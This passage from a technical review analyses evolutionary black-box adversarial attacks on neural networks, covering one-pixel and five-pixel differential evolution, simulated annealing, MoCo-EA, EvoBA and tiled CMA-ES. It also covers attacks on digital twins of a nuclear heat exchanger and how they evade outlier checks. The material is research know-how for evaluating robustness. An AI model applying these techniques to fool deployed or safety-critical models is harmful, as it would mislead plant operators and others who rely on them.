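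Some misclassifications are much easier to cause than others. The attack often made the network classify a cat as a dog, but rarely as a car. Allowing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on the All Convolutional Network from 68.71% to 86.53% and doubled the targeted success rate to 40.57%.

On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an older classifier, with 150 images resized to 227 by 227 pixels. Changing one pixel was enough to fool it on 16.04% of them, at an average of 25,600 evaluations. The wrong class it chose had an average probability of only 22.91%, because the search lowered the true class's probability without favouring any particular replacement. They kept the population at 400 although these images have 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so the starting candidates touch under 1% of the pixels in each image, compared with about a third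 for CIFAR-10. A longer search might therefore have succeeded on more images, though one pixel is also a much smaller part of a larger image.

### Is it better than guessing?

Su and colleagues compared DE with a random search that changes a random pixel to a random colour. DE's success rate was higher by 19 to 48 percentage points, with the smallest gap on the All Convolutional Network and the largest on VGG16. Random search fooled the All Convolutional Network on half of the images, so pixels that can change its label must be common. They seem to be rarer on VGG16, so guiding the search helps more there.

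It is unclear how much of DE's lead over random search comes from evolution, because the paper describes the random search inconsistently. It reports 100 random attempts per image, but also reports that DE and random search both used 80,000 evaluations. If 100 is right, DE's starting population alone contained four times as many guesses. If both used 80,000, the comparison is good evidence that the guided search helps.

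Trying only extreme colours is a stronger simple alternative to DE than random guessing. The successful attacks changed each colour channel of the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 levels. A mid-grey channel can move by only about 128, so many of the successful colours must be close to the ends of the range. An attacker could try just the eight colours whose channels are all either 0 or 255 at every position. This takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, fewer than DE's average for any of the three networks. The sweep would miss pixels that need a colour in between, and it would take about 412,000 queries on a 227 by 227 image. DE's advantage should therefore grow with the size of the image and the number of pixels to change, because a sweep soon has too many combinations to try.

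### Five pixels with smaller changes

A single pixel in a strange colour can be easy to see. In their 2018 paper, Su and colleagues allowed five pixels but added the size of the change to the fitness:

fitness = 0.25 × (probability of the true class) + 0.75 × (average colour change, scaled).

Lower values are better. Each candidate now has 25 numbers, and the population size and number of generations are unchanged. With F = 0.1, this attack changed the labels of 71.86%, 77.64% and 56.49% of images on the same three types of network. The average change was between 15 and 23 levels per channel, compared with well over 100 for the one-pixel attack. Changing five pixels fooled AlexNet on 31.87% of images, about twice the one-pixel rate. These figures also use the network's own prediction as the label to change, so the Kaggle results are the closer comparison for CIFAR-10.

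Finding the smaller changes took more queries. The search stops early only if the fitness falls below 0.007, which requires both a very low probability and a very small change. On average, every version used the full 40,000 evaluations.

The paper also tests DE's settings on the All Convolutional Network. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate only from 70.63% to 72.00%, while the average change grew from 20.3 to 25.7 levels. With short steps, DE apparently finds less conspicuous versions of changes that already work.

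For crossover, Su and colleagues treated the position and the colour as two blocks, each of which the child could inherit from its parent. This prevents crossover from combining the x of one pixel with the y of another, which could select a third pixel. But crossover made no clear difference. Success rates for nine combinations of settings ranged from 70.86% to 72.29%, a gap of about seven images in 500. Su and colleagues suggest that a position and a colour work only as a pair, so inheriting one without the other is useless. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit crossover having a benefit too small to detect with 500 images.

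### Why one pixel can change the answer

In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) traced the effect of a changed pixel through ResNet, a deep image classifier. A convolutional network computes feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image each learned pattern appears. Vargas and Su ran the network on the original and altered images and plotted the largest difference between the corresponding maps at each position in each layer. They called the result a propagation map.

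In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and spread from layer to layer until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map. The difference also spread in failed attacks. In one, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful example, and the probability of the true class fell from 99% to 52% without changing the label. In another, the probability fell only from 100% to 99%. On average, the spread looked similar in the 318 successful and 682 failed attacks. It therefore helps explain how one pixel can affect the output, but it doesn't predict which pixels will change the label.

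Their second experiment is more informative about the search. After each successful attack, they applied the same change to a different pixel, either a random one or one of the original pixel's eight neighbours. They started with 5,000 images for each network and counted only attacks on images that the network had classified correctly.

| Network | Original attack | Same change, random pixel | Same change, neighbouring pixel |
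|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 4.9% | 33.1% |
| ResNet | 33% | 3.1% | 31.3% |

Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of the image to which units in the network respond, rather than in single pixels. These networks slide small filters across the image. A 3 by 3 filter covers a given pixel in nine positions, and in six of them it also covers the pixel to its right. The two pixels therefore feed many of the same units, but with different weights. This difference may be why attacks on neighbouring pixels fail about two thirds of the time.

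This clustering helps explain why DE can work here. If good pixels were scattered at random, a short step from a good candidate would be no better than a random guess. On ResNet, a one-pixel move from a good candidate succeeds about ten times as often as a move to a random place. DE's steps become short when the population has gathered around such a patch.

### Better starting points and a different optimiser

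The same clustering might favour a search that concentrates on one area from the start. Zhou, Agrawal and Manocha (2022), in *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, replaced DE with simulated annealing, which keeps a single candidate and repeatedly tries a nearby one. It always accepts an improvement. It accepts a change that worsens the objective by ΔE with probability

exp(−ΔE / T),

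where the temperature T falls during the search. If the change worsens the objective by 0.1, the chance of acceptance is 37% at T = 0.1 but under 1% at T = 0.02. The search can thus leave a poor region early on and settles down later. Zhou and colleagues used a more elaborate version in which the temperature also controls how far away the next candidate may be.

They attacked ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet pictures, allowing 25 changed pixels and 15,000 queries per picture. The network classified 83 of the pictures correctly before the attack. It still classified 72 correctly after the DE attack from a public software library, but only 13 after simulated annealing from a random start.

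They also used StrAttack, an earlier method that spreads small changes over structured parts of an image, to map the areas that matter. They then started the search with random pixels from those areas in inverted colours. This left 11 pictures still classified correctly, two fewer than with a random start, and reduced the average number of queries over all pictures from 4,096 to 3,598. The DE attack averaged 11,032. The saving from the better start is small, and methods like StrAttack normally need the model's gradients.

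The DE attack averaged just 829 queries per successful attack, but the reported averages are consistent with each other only if the successes include the 17 pictures that the network had misclassified from the start.

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the optimisers. DE was designed for continuous numbers, whereas pixel positions and colours are whole numbers. It also spends many queries exploring parts of the image that don't matter. The query limit may matter just as much. With 25 pixels, a candidate has 125 numbers, and a population of 400 would reach only its 37th generation within 15,000 queries. The paper doesn't give the population size that DE used or test other sizes, so the experiment shows that simulated annealing beat one version of DE under a tight limit, but not which method is better when each has suitable settings.

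### Corrupted sensors instead of pixels

DE's encoding of a position and a new value also suits inputs that aren't images. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) applied it to neural operators, networks that predict a whole physical field from the conditions at its boundary. These models can replace slow simulations for monitoring a plant in real time. Their example is a heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced nuclear reactors. A conventional simulation of it takes 45 to 90 minutes, while the trained models need about two milliseconds.

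Roy and colleagues trained four types of model to predict a fluid's pressure and three components of its velocity at 3,977 locations. Each model takes 102 numbers as input: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. All four types had errors of about 1.3% to 1.5% on test data.

The attacker may replace k inputs, where k is 1, 3, 5 or 10. Each new value must lie within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. A candidate is a list of k pairs, each containing the index of an input, rounded to a whole number, and its replacement value. The population is 40 for k = 1 and rises to 400 for k = 10, and the search runs for up to 150 generations. Every mutant starts from the best candidate found so far instead of a random candidate a, which speeds up the search but reduces variety. CR is 1, so crossover is again inactive,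 and a local optimiser adjusts the replacement values at the end.

The fitness is the size of the change in the predicted field relative to the size of the original prediction. In the main results, an attack succeeds if this ratio exceeds 30%. Attacking 310 test cases on four models with four values of k gives 4,960 attacks.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Effective number of sensitive inputs |
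|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 31.9 |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 31.3 |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 4.4 |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 1.0 |

The last column is a measure that Roy and colleagues introduce to explain the differences. Let sᵢ be the sensitivity of the whole predicted field to input i, which they compute from the model's derivatives. The effective number of sensitive inputs is

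(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ².

If two inputs matter equally and the rest not at all, this value is 2² / 2 = 2. If all 102 matter equally, it is 102. POD-DeepONet has the lowest value, which should favour an attacker who can change only a few inputs, yet it resists most attacks. It builds each predicted field from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong the prediction can become. Once the attacker has altered its one sensitive input, changing others adds little. S-DeepONet has a few sensitive inputs and no such limit. It processes the heat values in order, and DE's changes to them clustered at the last few points, so DE found the sensitive inputs without access to the derivatives.

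As with the one-pixel attack, the random baseline got far fewer attempts than DE. Random changes succeeded in at most 8.7% of cases, and in 1.0% for S-DeepONet at k = 3, where DE reached 94.5%. But random search had only 50 attempts per case. At k = 3, DE scores 120 random candidates in its starting population alone, and it typically runs for 80 to 120 generations, or about 10,000 to 14,000 evaluations. The difference in success rates is so large that guided search very probably helps, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

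Roy and colleagues also compared DE with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and trims the result to the limit. DE did far better on S-DeepONet (94% against 6% at k = 3) and on POD-DeepONet. PGD did better on NOMAD for three of the four values of k (82% against 66% at k = 10, for example). Roy and colleagues attribute DE's advantage to gradients that are a poor guide in the first two models. PGD's settings may also have contributed, since it took only 100 steps of size 0.01. If each step moves a value by at most 0.01, PGD can move it by at most half the width of the permitted range, while DE can jump anywhere within that range.

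A large change in the prediction doesn't always mean the network is flawed. At k = 1, every successful attack on three of the models altered the fluid's speed or temperature, and even a perfect simulator would predict a different flow if given a false speed. The prediction is still wrong about the real plant, so the danger to an operator remains. Showing that the network is flawed would require comparing its output with a simulation of the altered inputs.

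The claim that these attacks escape detection is strongest for k = 1, where every successful attack passed a standard check for outputs more than three standard deviations from normal. When more inputs were changed, at most 28% passed, and none of the attacks on S-DeepONet did. The altered inputs could also reveal an attack. The heat flux follows a smooth curve that falls to zero at both ends of the wall, but the attacker can insert only values above about 6,300 watts per square metre. Attacks on S-DeepONet often changed the last points, which creates a sudden jump at the end of the curve that comparing neighbouring sensors would probably detect.

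## Which of selection, recombination and mutation does the work?

Turning crossover on made no clear difference to Su and colleagues' five-pixel attack. GenAttack always combines selection, recombination and mutation, so we can't tell from its success rate what each contributes. One way to find out is an ablation, which means removing or replacing one operator, keeping the rest of the search the same, and checking whether the attack gets worse.

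### What a fair test needs

The versions with and without an operator must attack the same images under the same limit and with the same number of queries. Comparing them after the same number of generations would be unfair, because some operators use more queries per generation. Each version also needs its own settings. A mutation rate that works well alongside crossover may be too low without it, and a poor result would then come from the rate rather than the missing crossover.

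An attacker can remove selection by drawing parents and survivors at random while still stopping at the first success. Without mutation, the search can only rearrange the values in its starting population, and a small population soon loses most of them. Suppose GenAttack's six candidates are equally likely to become parents. At any pixel, the value of a candidate other than the elite has a 40% chance, or (5/6)⁵, of disappearing in one generation because none of the five children copies it. After roughly ten generations, all six candidates typically carry the same starting value at that pixel, and selection makes this happen sooner. For nearly all of the roughly 2,200 generations in GenAttack's median run on Inception-v3, crossover could only rearrange changes that mutation had made since the start.

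Crossover is harder to test because it both passes useful values between candidates and changes a candidate a great deal in one step. The large change might help even if the new values were random. Jones (1995), in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search*, proposed a control that separates these effects. The search picks one parent as usual but crosses it with a new random candidate, which has nothing useful to pass on. If this version does as well as the original, crossover is only acting as a large mutation, or macromutation, and a simpler search without a population might do as well or better. Jones's thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), calls this the "headless chicken" test.

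True crossover sometimes beats the random-mate version, as it did on both benchmark tasks in *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011). In *Linear Selection*, Graff, Poli and Moraglio evolved 200-bit strings towards all zeros with a population of 500. True crossover did best, while the random-mate version made no progress when the crossover probability was 50% or 100%.

A win for true crossover over random-mate crossover is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of each random-mate child is random, which ruins a good candidate. If the model were linear, a child of a nearly successful perturbation and random noise would keep only about half of the good parent's effect. True crossover should therefore win easily late in an attack, even if it is no better than a well-tuned mutation. A full test also needs a mutation-only version that is free to take large steps. *An Investigation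 into the Search Characteristics of Hillclimbing Algorithms* found that, on several artificial problems, hill climbers that change many bits at once did relatively better than one that changes a single bit.

### When should mixing two perturbations help?

In the earlier linear model with 10,000 inputs, the best possible perturbation raises the score by 1. Value-by-value crossover takes each value from either parent with equal probability. Each value affects the score independently, so the child's expected score is halfway between its parents' scores. Crossover therefore gains nothing on average. Any progress comes from the variation among the children, because selection keeps the best ones.

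That variation depends on how much the parents differ. If both are random starting candidates, the child's score typically differs by about 0.004 from the halfway point between the parents' scores. If both are freshly mutated copies of the same elite, the difference is about 0.0012, compared with 0.0016 for one mutation at GenAttack's initial settings. Crossover therefore produces more variation than mutation at first, but less as the candidates become more alike.

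The effect of crossover also depends on which values a child inherits together from one parent. Suppose one parent has a useful change in the left half of the image, the other has one in the right half, and each change raises the score by 0.02. A crossover that copies whole halves can produce a child with both changes, which gains 0.04, or a child with neither. A crossover that chooses each value separately passes on about half of each change, so nearly every child gains about 0.02, no more than its parents did. Scores vary more among children when crossover copies whole regions, but selection can discard the children that score worse.

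However, mutation also works well when effects add up like this. A change that helps at one pixel still helps whatever happens elsewhere, so a single candidate can collect improvements one at a time. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, compares the two methods on a "Royal Road" function, which raises a string's score for each complete block of correct bits. A simple hill climber had beaten a genetic algorithm on this function, even though the problem seems ideal for crossover. An idealised genetic algorithm was significantly faster than the hill climber, so recombination can help, but an ordinary genetic algorithm may not get the benefit.

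Mixing two perturbations should fail when each works only as a whole. Suppose one parent fools the model by changing pixels 1 and 2, the other by changing pixels 3 and 4, and changing only one pixel of a pair has no effect. A child that takes each pixel's value from either parent with equal probability inherits at least one complete pair 44% of the time. If each parent instead relies on ten changes, the child inherits a complete set only 0.2% of the time.

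Graff and colleagues tested an extreme case called OneMix. A string's score is normally its number of ones, but if that number is even and below half the string's length, the score rises as ones disappear. The best string is all zeros. Whether the number of ones is even depends on every bit, so mixing two good strings often gives a bad one. Under ordinary selection, the search moved towards the best string when the crossover probability was below 14%, and towards all ones, a worse solution, when it was above 18%.

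Eshelman found that certain highly disruptive crossover operators make the search more effective. The same work also covers restarts, preventing similar candidates from mating, and elitism, which limits the damage from poor offspring.

### A crossover that follows the gradient

*MoCo-EA* starts from the claim that value-by-value crossover breaks up successful perturbations. It replaces this operator with a search along a curve between the parents. For parents δ₁ and δ₂, the curve is

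B(t) = (1 − t)² δ₁ + 2t(1 − t) δ_c + t² δ₂,

where t runs from 0 at one parent to 1 at the other. This is a quadratic Bézier curve, and the control point δ_c determines how it bends. The control point starts halfway between the parents, which makes the curve a straight line. The algorithm then computes the model's loss at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and uses the gradient to move δ_c in the direction that raises the loss. After five such steps, it scores several points on the curve and keeps the best one from each half as the two children.

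*MoCo-EA* used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. To test the curves by themselves, it ran PGD twice on one image to get two successful perturbations, then optimised a curve between them for 30 steps. At least 99.9% of the points on these curves also fooled the model. But on ImageNet, a straight line did nearly as well, with 100% of points successful under the L-infinity and L2 limits and 97.6% under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes. The curves did much better than straight lines when the two perturbations came from different images and each point had to fool the model on both. About 99% or more of the points on the curves succeeded, compared with 12% to 37% on straight lines.

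The attack works on one image at a time, and straight lines already worked well in that setting. The paper also doesn't measure how often value-by-value crossover of two successful perturbations produces an unsuccessful one, so its starting claim remains untested.

The table compares the full attack with a conventional genetic algorithm that uses value-by-value crossover. Both use a population of 30 and count any wrong class as a success. The query counts are averages over all attempts, including failures.

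| Dataset and limit | Success, conventional | Success, Bézier | Queries, conventional | Queries, Bézier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.3% | 100% | 12,329 | 628 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 6.7% | 100% | 28,052 | 513 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 10 | 56.7% | 100% | 13,966 | 375 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 83.3% | 100% | 16,446 | 375 |
| ImageNet, L2 2 | 13.3% | 100% | 26,103 | 375 |
| ImageNet, L1 75 | 33.3% | 100% | 20,143 | 340 |

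The percentages are consistent with tests on only 30 images each. The differences are still too large to be chance, but they don't show that better recombination was the cause. Under the L-infinity and L2 limits on ImageNet, every attack took exactly 375 queries: 30 for the starting population, 315 for one round of crossover and 30 to score the result. If the starting candidates were random noise, as in the main description of the algorithm, the parents had no evolved improvements to combine. The search also stops at the first success, so crossover never combines two successful perturbations.

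The gradient steps are a more likely cause. If the attack uses the same step size as the separate curve experiments, each step moves a value in the control point by about 0.01. The middle of the curve moves half as far, so five steps in the same direction shift it by about 0.025, more than the ImageNet limit of 4/255 (0.016). Five steps could therefore build most of a gradient attack from almost any pair of parents. Giving a single parent the same number of gradient steps, with no partner, would test this. *MoCo-EA* doesn't include this control, nor does it test a random mate or a mutation-only version.

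The crossover needs gradients, so it also cannot be used directly in a black-box attack. *MoCo-EA* states that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and its query counts include only forward passes. One round of crossover also needs 225 gradient computations, whereas an entire 40-step PGD attack needs 40 forward passes and 40 gradient computations. An attacker without access to gradients who estimated each one naively, with two queries per input value, would need about 1.4 million queries for one round on a CIFAR-10 image. The 375 queries in the table are therefore not comparable with GenAttack's counts.

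In one experiment relevant to search without gradients, the researchers rounded every input value to one of six levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The control point then mostly stays at the midpoint, and the children are weighted averages of their parents. The attack still succeeded on 53.8% of 7,510 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 13.5% for PGD, and on 32 of 100 ImageNet images, compared with 17 for PGD. Selection, averaging and mutation can evidently find some adversarial perturbations without useful gradients, but the comparison omits the conventional genetic algorithm, so the contribution of averaging is unknown. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, had a 0% success rate on the rounded CIFAR-10 images, which is odd because it normally includes Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

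On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist perturbations, where gradients work normally, the Bézier attack succeeded on 40.5% of images and AutoAttack on 40.3%.

### Mutation without recombination

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) uses no crossover. The attack is untargeted, limits the L0 norm and needs only the top class and its probability. It keeps one parent, initially the original image. In each generation it makes G copies of the parent, sets one randomly chosen pixel in each to a random new value, and queries the model on all of them. The copy with the lowest probability for the true class becomes the next parent, even if that probability is higher than the old parent's. The number of changed pixels therefore grows by about one per generation.

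The baseline was a random attack that changes many pixels of the original image at once and starts over after every failure. The table shows averages for successful attacks on undefended models. A changed pixel in a colour image counts as three changed values.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EvoBA, G = 10 | 100% | 301 | 29.3 |
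| MNIST | EvoBA, G = 20 | 100% | 549 | 26.9 |
| MNIST | EvoBA, G = 40 | 100% | 894 | 21.9 |
| MNIST | Random | 60.5% | 576 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | EvoBA, G = 30 | 100% | 179 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 69.5% | 161 | 97.2 |
| ImageNet | EvoBA, G = 15 | 100% | 1,242 | 247.3 |
| ImageNet | EvoBA, G = 20 | 100% | 1,413 | 211.0 |

Ilie and colleagues tested EvoBA, which uses mutation and selection without crossover, on 200 images from MNIST, 2,000 from CIFAR-10 and 50 from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average attack changed about six pixels over six generations. Mutation and selection are enough to fool these classifiers, but the results don't show whether crossover would help, because there is no version of EvoBA with crossover to compare.

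The random attack is also only a rough test of selection, because it changes far more pixels per attempt than EvoBA and never builds on an earlier attempt. With fewer than 112 queries on CIFAR-10, it had the higher success rate, because changing many pixels at once quickly fools the model on the easiest images. A cleaner control would change only EvoBA's selection step, promoting a random child instead of the best one.

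Ilie and colleagues also ran SimBA, which keeps one candidate, tries a fixed change to one pixel at a time and accepts it if the true class becomes less likely. It succeeded on all 50 CIFAR-10 images with an average of 207 queries, so EvoBA's 30 children per generation saved few queries. On MNIST, SimBA succeeded on only 56% of images, but its changes are smaller than EvoBA's, so the gap may be due more to mutation size than to competition among children.

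For the attacks described so far, Su and colleagues' test comes closest to a clean ablation of crossover, because GenAttack's published success rates come from all three operators together and EvoBA has no crossover to remove. Su and colleagues' test still leaves some recombination in place, since differential evolution's mutation combines three candidates. A random-mate version would replace the difference between two members of the population with the difference between two random points.

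### Selection in a small population

In EvoBA, the next parent is the best of G children, so a larger G means stronger selection. If the effects of random changes follow a bell curve, the best of 40 children is about 1.4 times as far above average as the best of 10. The MNIST results fit this fairly well. Quadrupling G cut the number of changed pixels by a quarter, so each generation made about 1.34 times as much progress, but it also tripled the number of queries. Stronger selection is therefore worthwhile only if a smaller perturbation matters more than fewer queries.

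The printed pseudocode casts some doubt on this explanation. It chooses the pixel once per generation, so all G children change the same pixel and differ only in its new value. Ten random greys will usually include one close to the best, so trying 40 should help much less than it did. The program that produced the results may instead choose a pixel separately for each child.

Lowering the temperature in GenAttack also reduces the effect of crossover, because both draws pick the same parent more often. With the three candidates in the earlier worked example, about 58% of children have two different parents at a temperature of 1, 28% at 0.3 and 1.3% at 0.1. When fitness gaps are as large as in that example, GenAttack at its lowest published temperature is practically a mutation-only search. Crossover has more effect when the candidates' fitnesses are close together.

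Selection can also be too weak. If six candidates have equal chances of becoming parents, only 31% of children have the elite as a parent. The other 69% of queries evaluate mixtures of weaker candidates. Elitism prevents the search from losing its best candidate but doesn't make it explore around that candidate. Weak selection also doesn't preserve much variety in such a small group, because values still disappear by chance.

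Very strong selection fills the population with near-copies of one candidate. Graff and colleagues describe two standard measures of this effect. Takeover time is how long selection alone needs to fill the population with copies of the best starting candidate, and loss of diversity is the share of candidates that selection never picks. A short takeover time is risky because the search has no alternatives left if the leading candidate reaches a dead end. EvoBA has no alternatives from the start and still succeeded on every image, so dead ends must be rare or easy to leave on undefended classifiers with a loose enough limit.

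Variety in the population matters more when mutation is weak. The conventional genetic algorithm in *MoCo-EA* mutates only a fifth of its children, with noise whose standard deviation is 2% of the L-infinity limit, so it depends heavily on the values it starts with. On CIFAR-10, raising its population from 15 to 30 and then 45 increased its success rate from 76.7% to 93.3% and 96.7%, but also increased the average number of queries from 9,122 to 12,329 and 15,286. Stronger mutation might have supplied the missing variety without a larger population.

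## How can the search cope with images of 150,000 numbers?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. An attacker with 5,000 queries has one query for every 30 values. On a linear model, each query measures the combined effect of one perturbation, which gives one equation in 150,528 unknown weights. After k queries in random directions, the best perturbation the attacker can build has about √(k/n) of the greatest possible effect for its Euclidean length, where n is the number of values in the image. This is 18% for 5,000 queries and 8% for 1,000. If the image had only 2,700 values, 1,000 queries would give 61%.

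A larger population or a better crossover can't solve this problem, because neither adds information. The usual remedy is to search over a shorter list of numbers and use a fixed rule to expand it into a full perturbation. Any such rule makes some perturbations impossible to find, so the search can fail even when a valid one exists within the limit.

### One value per tile

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, divided the image into square tiles and changed every pixel in a tile by the same amount. Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, so with 30 tiles along each side, each tile is about ten pixels wide. The search then has to choose 900 numbers, or 2,700 if each colour channel has its own. The paper gives only the "number of tiles", but this must mean tiles per side, since it goes up to 32 for CIFAR-10 images, which are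 32 pixels wide. GenAttack's resized noise grid also reduces how many numbers the search must choose, but it blends each value into its neighbours.

Earlier work on gradient estimation found that the gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels, and tiling relies on this. In a linear model, if all the weights in a 100-pixel tile have the same sign, one value for the whole tile works as well as a separate value for each pixel. If the weights are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the best tiled perturbation has only about a tenth of the effect of the best pixel-by-pixel one. In either case, the attacker can't use fine textures, as with GenAttack's grid.

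Tiles also make random noise much more effective. Meunier and colleagues set each tile to +ε or −ε with equal probability. With ε = 0.05, a single query using this noise often changed the label on all three ImageNet classifiers they tested. The best number of tiles was the same for every classifier and noise level.

This is compatible with the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that fairly strong Gaussian noise caused no errors in a digit classifier, because that noise changed each pixel independently and its effects mostly cancelled. When the weights within a 100-pixel tile agree, the changes to its pixels all shift the score in the same direction, and cancellation happens only between tiles. The typical shift in the score is then √100, or ten, times as large as with independent noise of the same strength. Larger tiles would increase the shift further until the weights inside a tile stopped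 agreeing, which would explain why there is a best size.

### Evolution strategies with one parent

An evolution strategy searches mainly by random mutation and adapts the size or shape of its mutations along the way. These methods normally search over unlimited numbers, so Meunier and colleagues first removed the L-infinity limit from the problem. In their continuous version, the change to a tile is

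ε × tanh(t),

where t can be any number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. It is 0 at t = 0, 0.76 at t = 1 and 0.995 at t = 3, so large values of t put the tile close to the end of its permitted range.

Their other version allows only the two ends, +ε and −ε, because successful gradient attacks mostly finish there. Each tile has two numbers, a and b, and the change is +ε with probability

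eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If a and b are equal, +ε and −ε are equally likely. If a is larger than b by 2, the probability of +ε is 88%. The search adjusts a and b, and each query tests one random draw from the resulting probabilities.

In both versions, a perturbation exactly at the ends of the range corresponds to infinitely large numbers, so a method whose steps can grow quickly has an advantage.

The simplest method used is the (1+1) evolution strategy, which has one parent and one child per generation. The child is the parent plus σ times a random vector. If the child is at least as good, it becomes the parent and σ doubles. Otherwise σ shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 16%. Four failures halve σ, which cancels one success, so σ settles where about one child in five succeeds. If more succeed, the steps are too small and σ grows.

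The random vector usually comes from a Gaussian distribution, but the Cauchy distribution worked better. A standard Gaussian number almost never exceeds 10 in absolute value, while a standard Cauchy number does about 6% of the time. With Cauchy noise, a few of a child's tiles therefore change a lot, often reaching one end of their range, while most change moderately.

### How CMA-ES learns where to mutate

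The (1+1) strategy adapts only the overall size of its steps. Covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA-ES, also learns which directions to mutate along. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the algorithm. It doesn't keep a population from one generation to the next. It keeps a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, and draws each new candidate from

x = m + σ × N(0, C),

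where N(0, C) is a random vector from a Gaussian distribution. The matrix C has an entry for every pair of numbers in the search. The entries on its diagonal set how widely each number varies, and the others set how strongly two numbers vary together. At the start, C normally gives every number the same variance and no link to any other.

The attacker queries the model on all the candidates and ranks them. The new mean is a weighted average of the best ones, often the top half, with better candidates weighted more. This is a form of recombination with many parents. On a linear model, averaging the selected steps keeps their average gain and partly cancels their random parts, which add nothing to the gain.

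The covariance update makes steps like the successful ones more likely. Let yᵢ be the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, and let wᵢ be its weight. In its basic form, the update is

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂) C + c₁ p pᵀ + c₂ Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ.

The product yᵢ yᵢᵀ is a table whose entry for tiles j and k is the j-th number in yᵢ times the k-th. The entry is positive when the two tiles moved the same way and negative when they moved in opposite ways. The vector p, called the evolution path, is a sum of the mean's recent moves in which older moves count less, so it points in a direction the search has kept moving over several generations. The learning rates c₁ and c₂ determine how quickly new information replaces old.

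Suppose a search over two tiles has m = (0, 0) and σ = 1, and its best two candidates are (1.0, 1.2) and (0.5, 0.8), with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The new mean is (0.80, 1.04). If we leave out the path and set c₂ = 0.2, the variances of the two tiles change from 1 and 1 to 0.94 and 1.02, and their covariance rises from 0 to 0.18. The next candidates will therefore tend to raise or lower both tiles together.

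The step size has its own rule:

σ ← σ × exp[(c/d) × (‖q‖ / E − 1)].

Here q is a second evolution path, rescaled so that its expected length doesn't depend on its direction. E is its expected length under random selection, roughly √n for n numbers, and c and d are constants that control how fast the step size changes. If the mean keeps moving in the same direction, q is longer than E and the steps grow. If successive moves cancel out, q is shorter and the steps shrink.

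CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it works the same whether the fitness is the target class's probability or its log-odds, although this choice matters a great deal for GenAttack.

### Why the full matrix is too large

For a 224 by 224 colour image, the covariance matrix C would have 150,528², or about 22.7 billion, entries and take up 181 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. *LM-CMA* (2015) describes the original CMA-ES as impractical for far more than 1,000 variables, because its memory use and computing time grow with the square of their number.

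The attacker also needs enough queries to fill the matrix with useful information, so more memory alone wouldn't solve the problem. Hansen recommends a learning rate c₂ of about μ/n², where μ is the effective number of selected candidates, and a generation typically contains about 4μ candidates. Replacing most of the original matrix therefore takes about 4n² queries, or 90 billion for this image. A much higher learning rate would make the search fail, because a few noisy samples would dominate the matrix. The attacker can use the evolution path to learn a single dominant direction in a number of queries proportional to n, but that may still be more than 100,000 here.

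The usual shortcut is to keep only the diagonal of C, which needs 150,528 numbers instead of 22.7 billion and means each value's variance can adapt faster. In the two-tile example, the diagonal version would learn the variances 0.94 and 1.02 but not the covariance of 0.18 between the tiles. According to *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019), the diagonal version becomes inefficient when the variables depend strongly on one another, and users rarely know in advance whether they do. One proposal is to start with the diagonal version and switch to the full matrix after 100 evaluations per variable. With 7,500 variables, the switch would come after 750,000 queries, by which time most attacks have ended.

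### Results with tiles

Meunier and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05. They ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 images, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image. They also ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images, with randomly chosen target classes and up to 100,000 queries per image. The table gives their results with 50 tiles along each side. They report no targeted results for the last three methods.

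| Search method | Untargeted success | Median queries | Average queries | Targeted success | Median queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 259 | 630 | 100% | 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 191 | 623 | 94.0% | 3,797 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 97.3% | 63 | 510 | 83.2% | 6,049 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, only +ε or −ε | 97.4% | 38 | 485 | 64.2% | 4,619 |
| Gaussian (1+1) | 92.8% | 66 | 661 | – | – |
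| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 149 | 699 | – | – |
| Random search | 38.2% | 5 | 527 | – | – |

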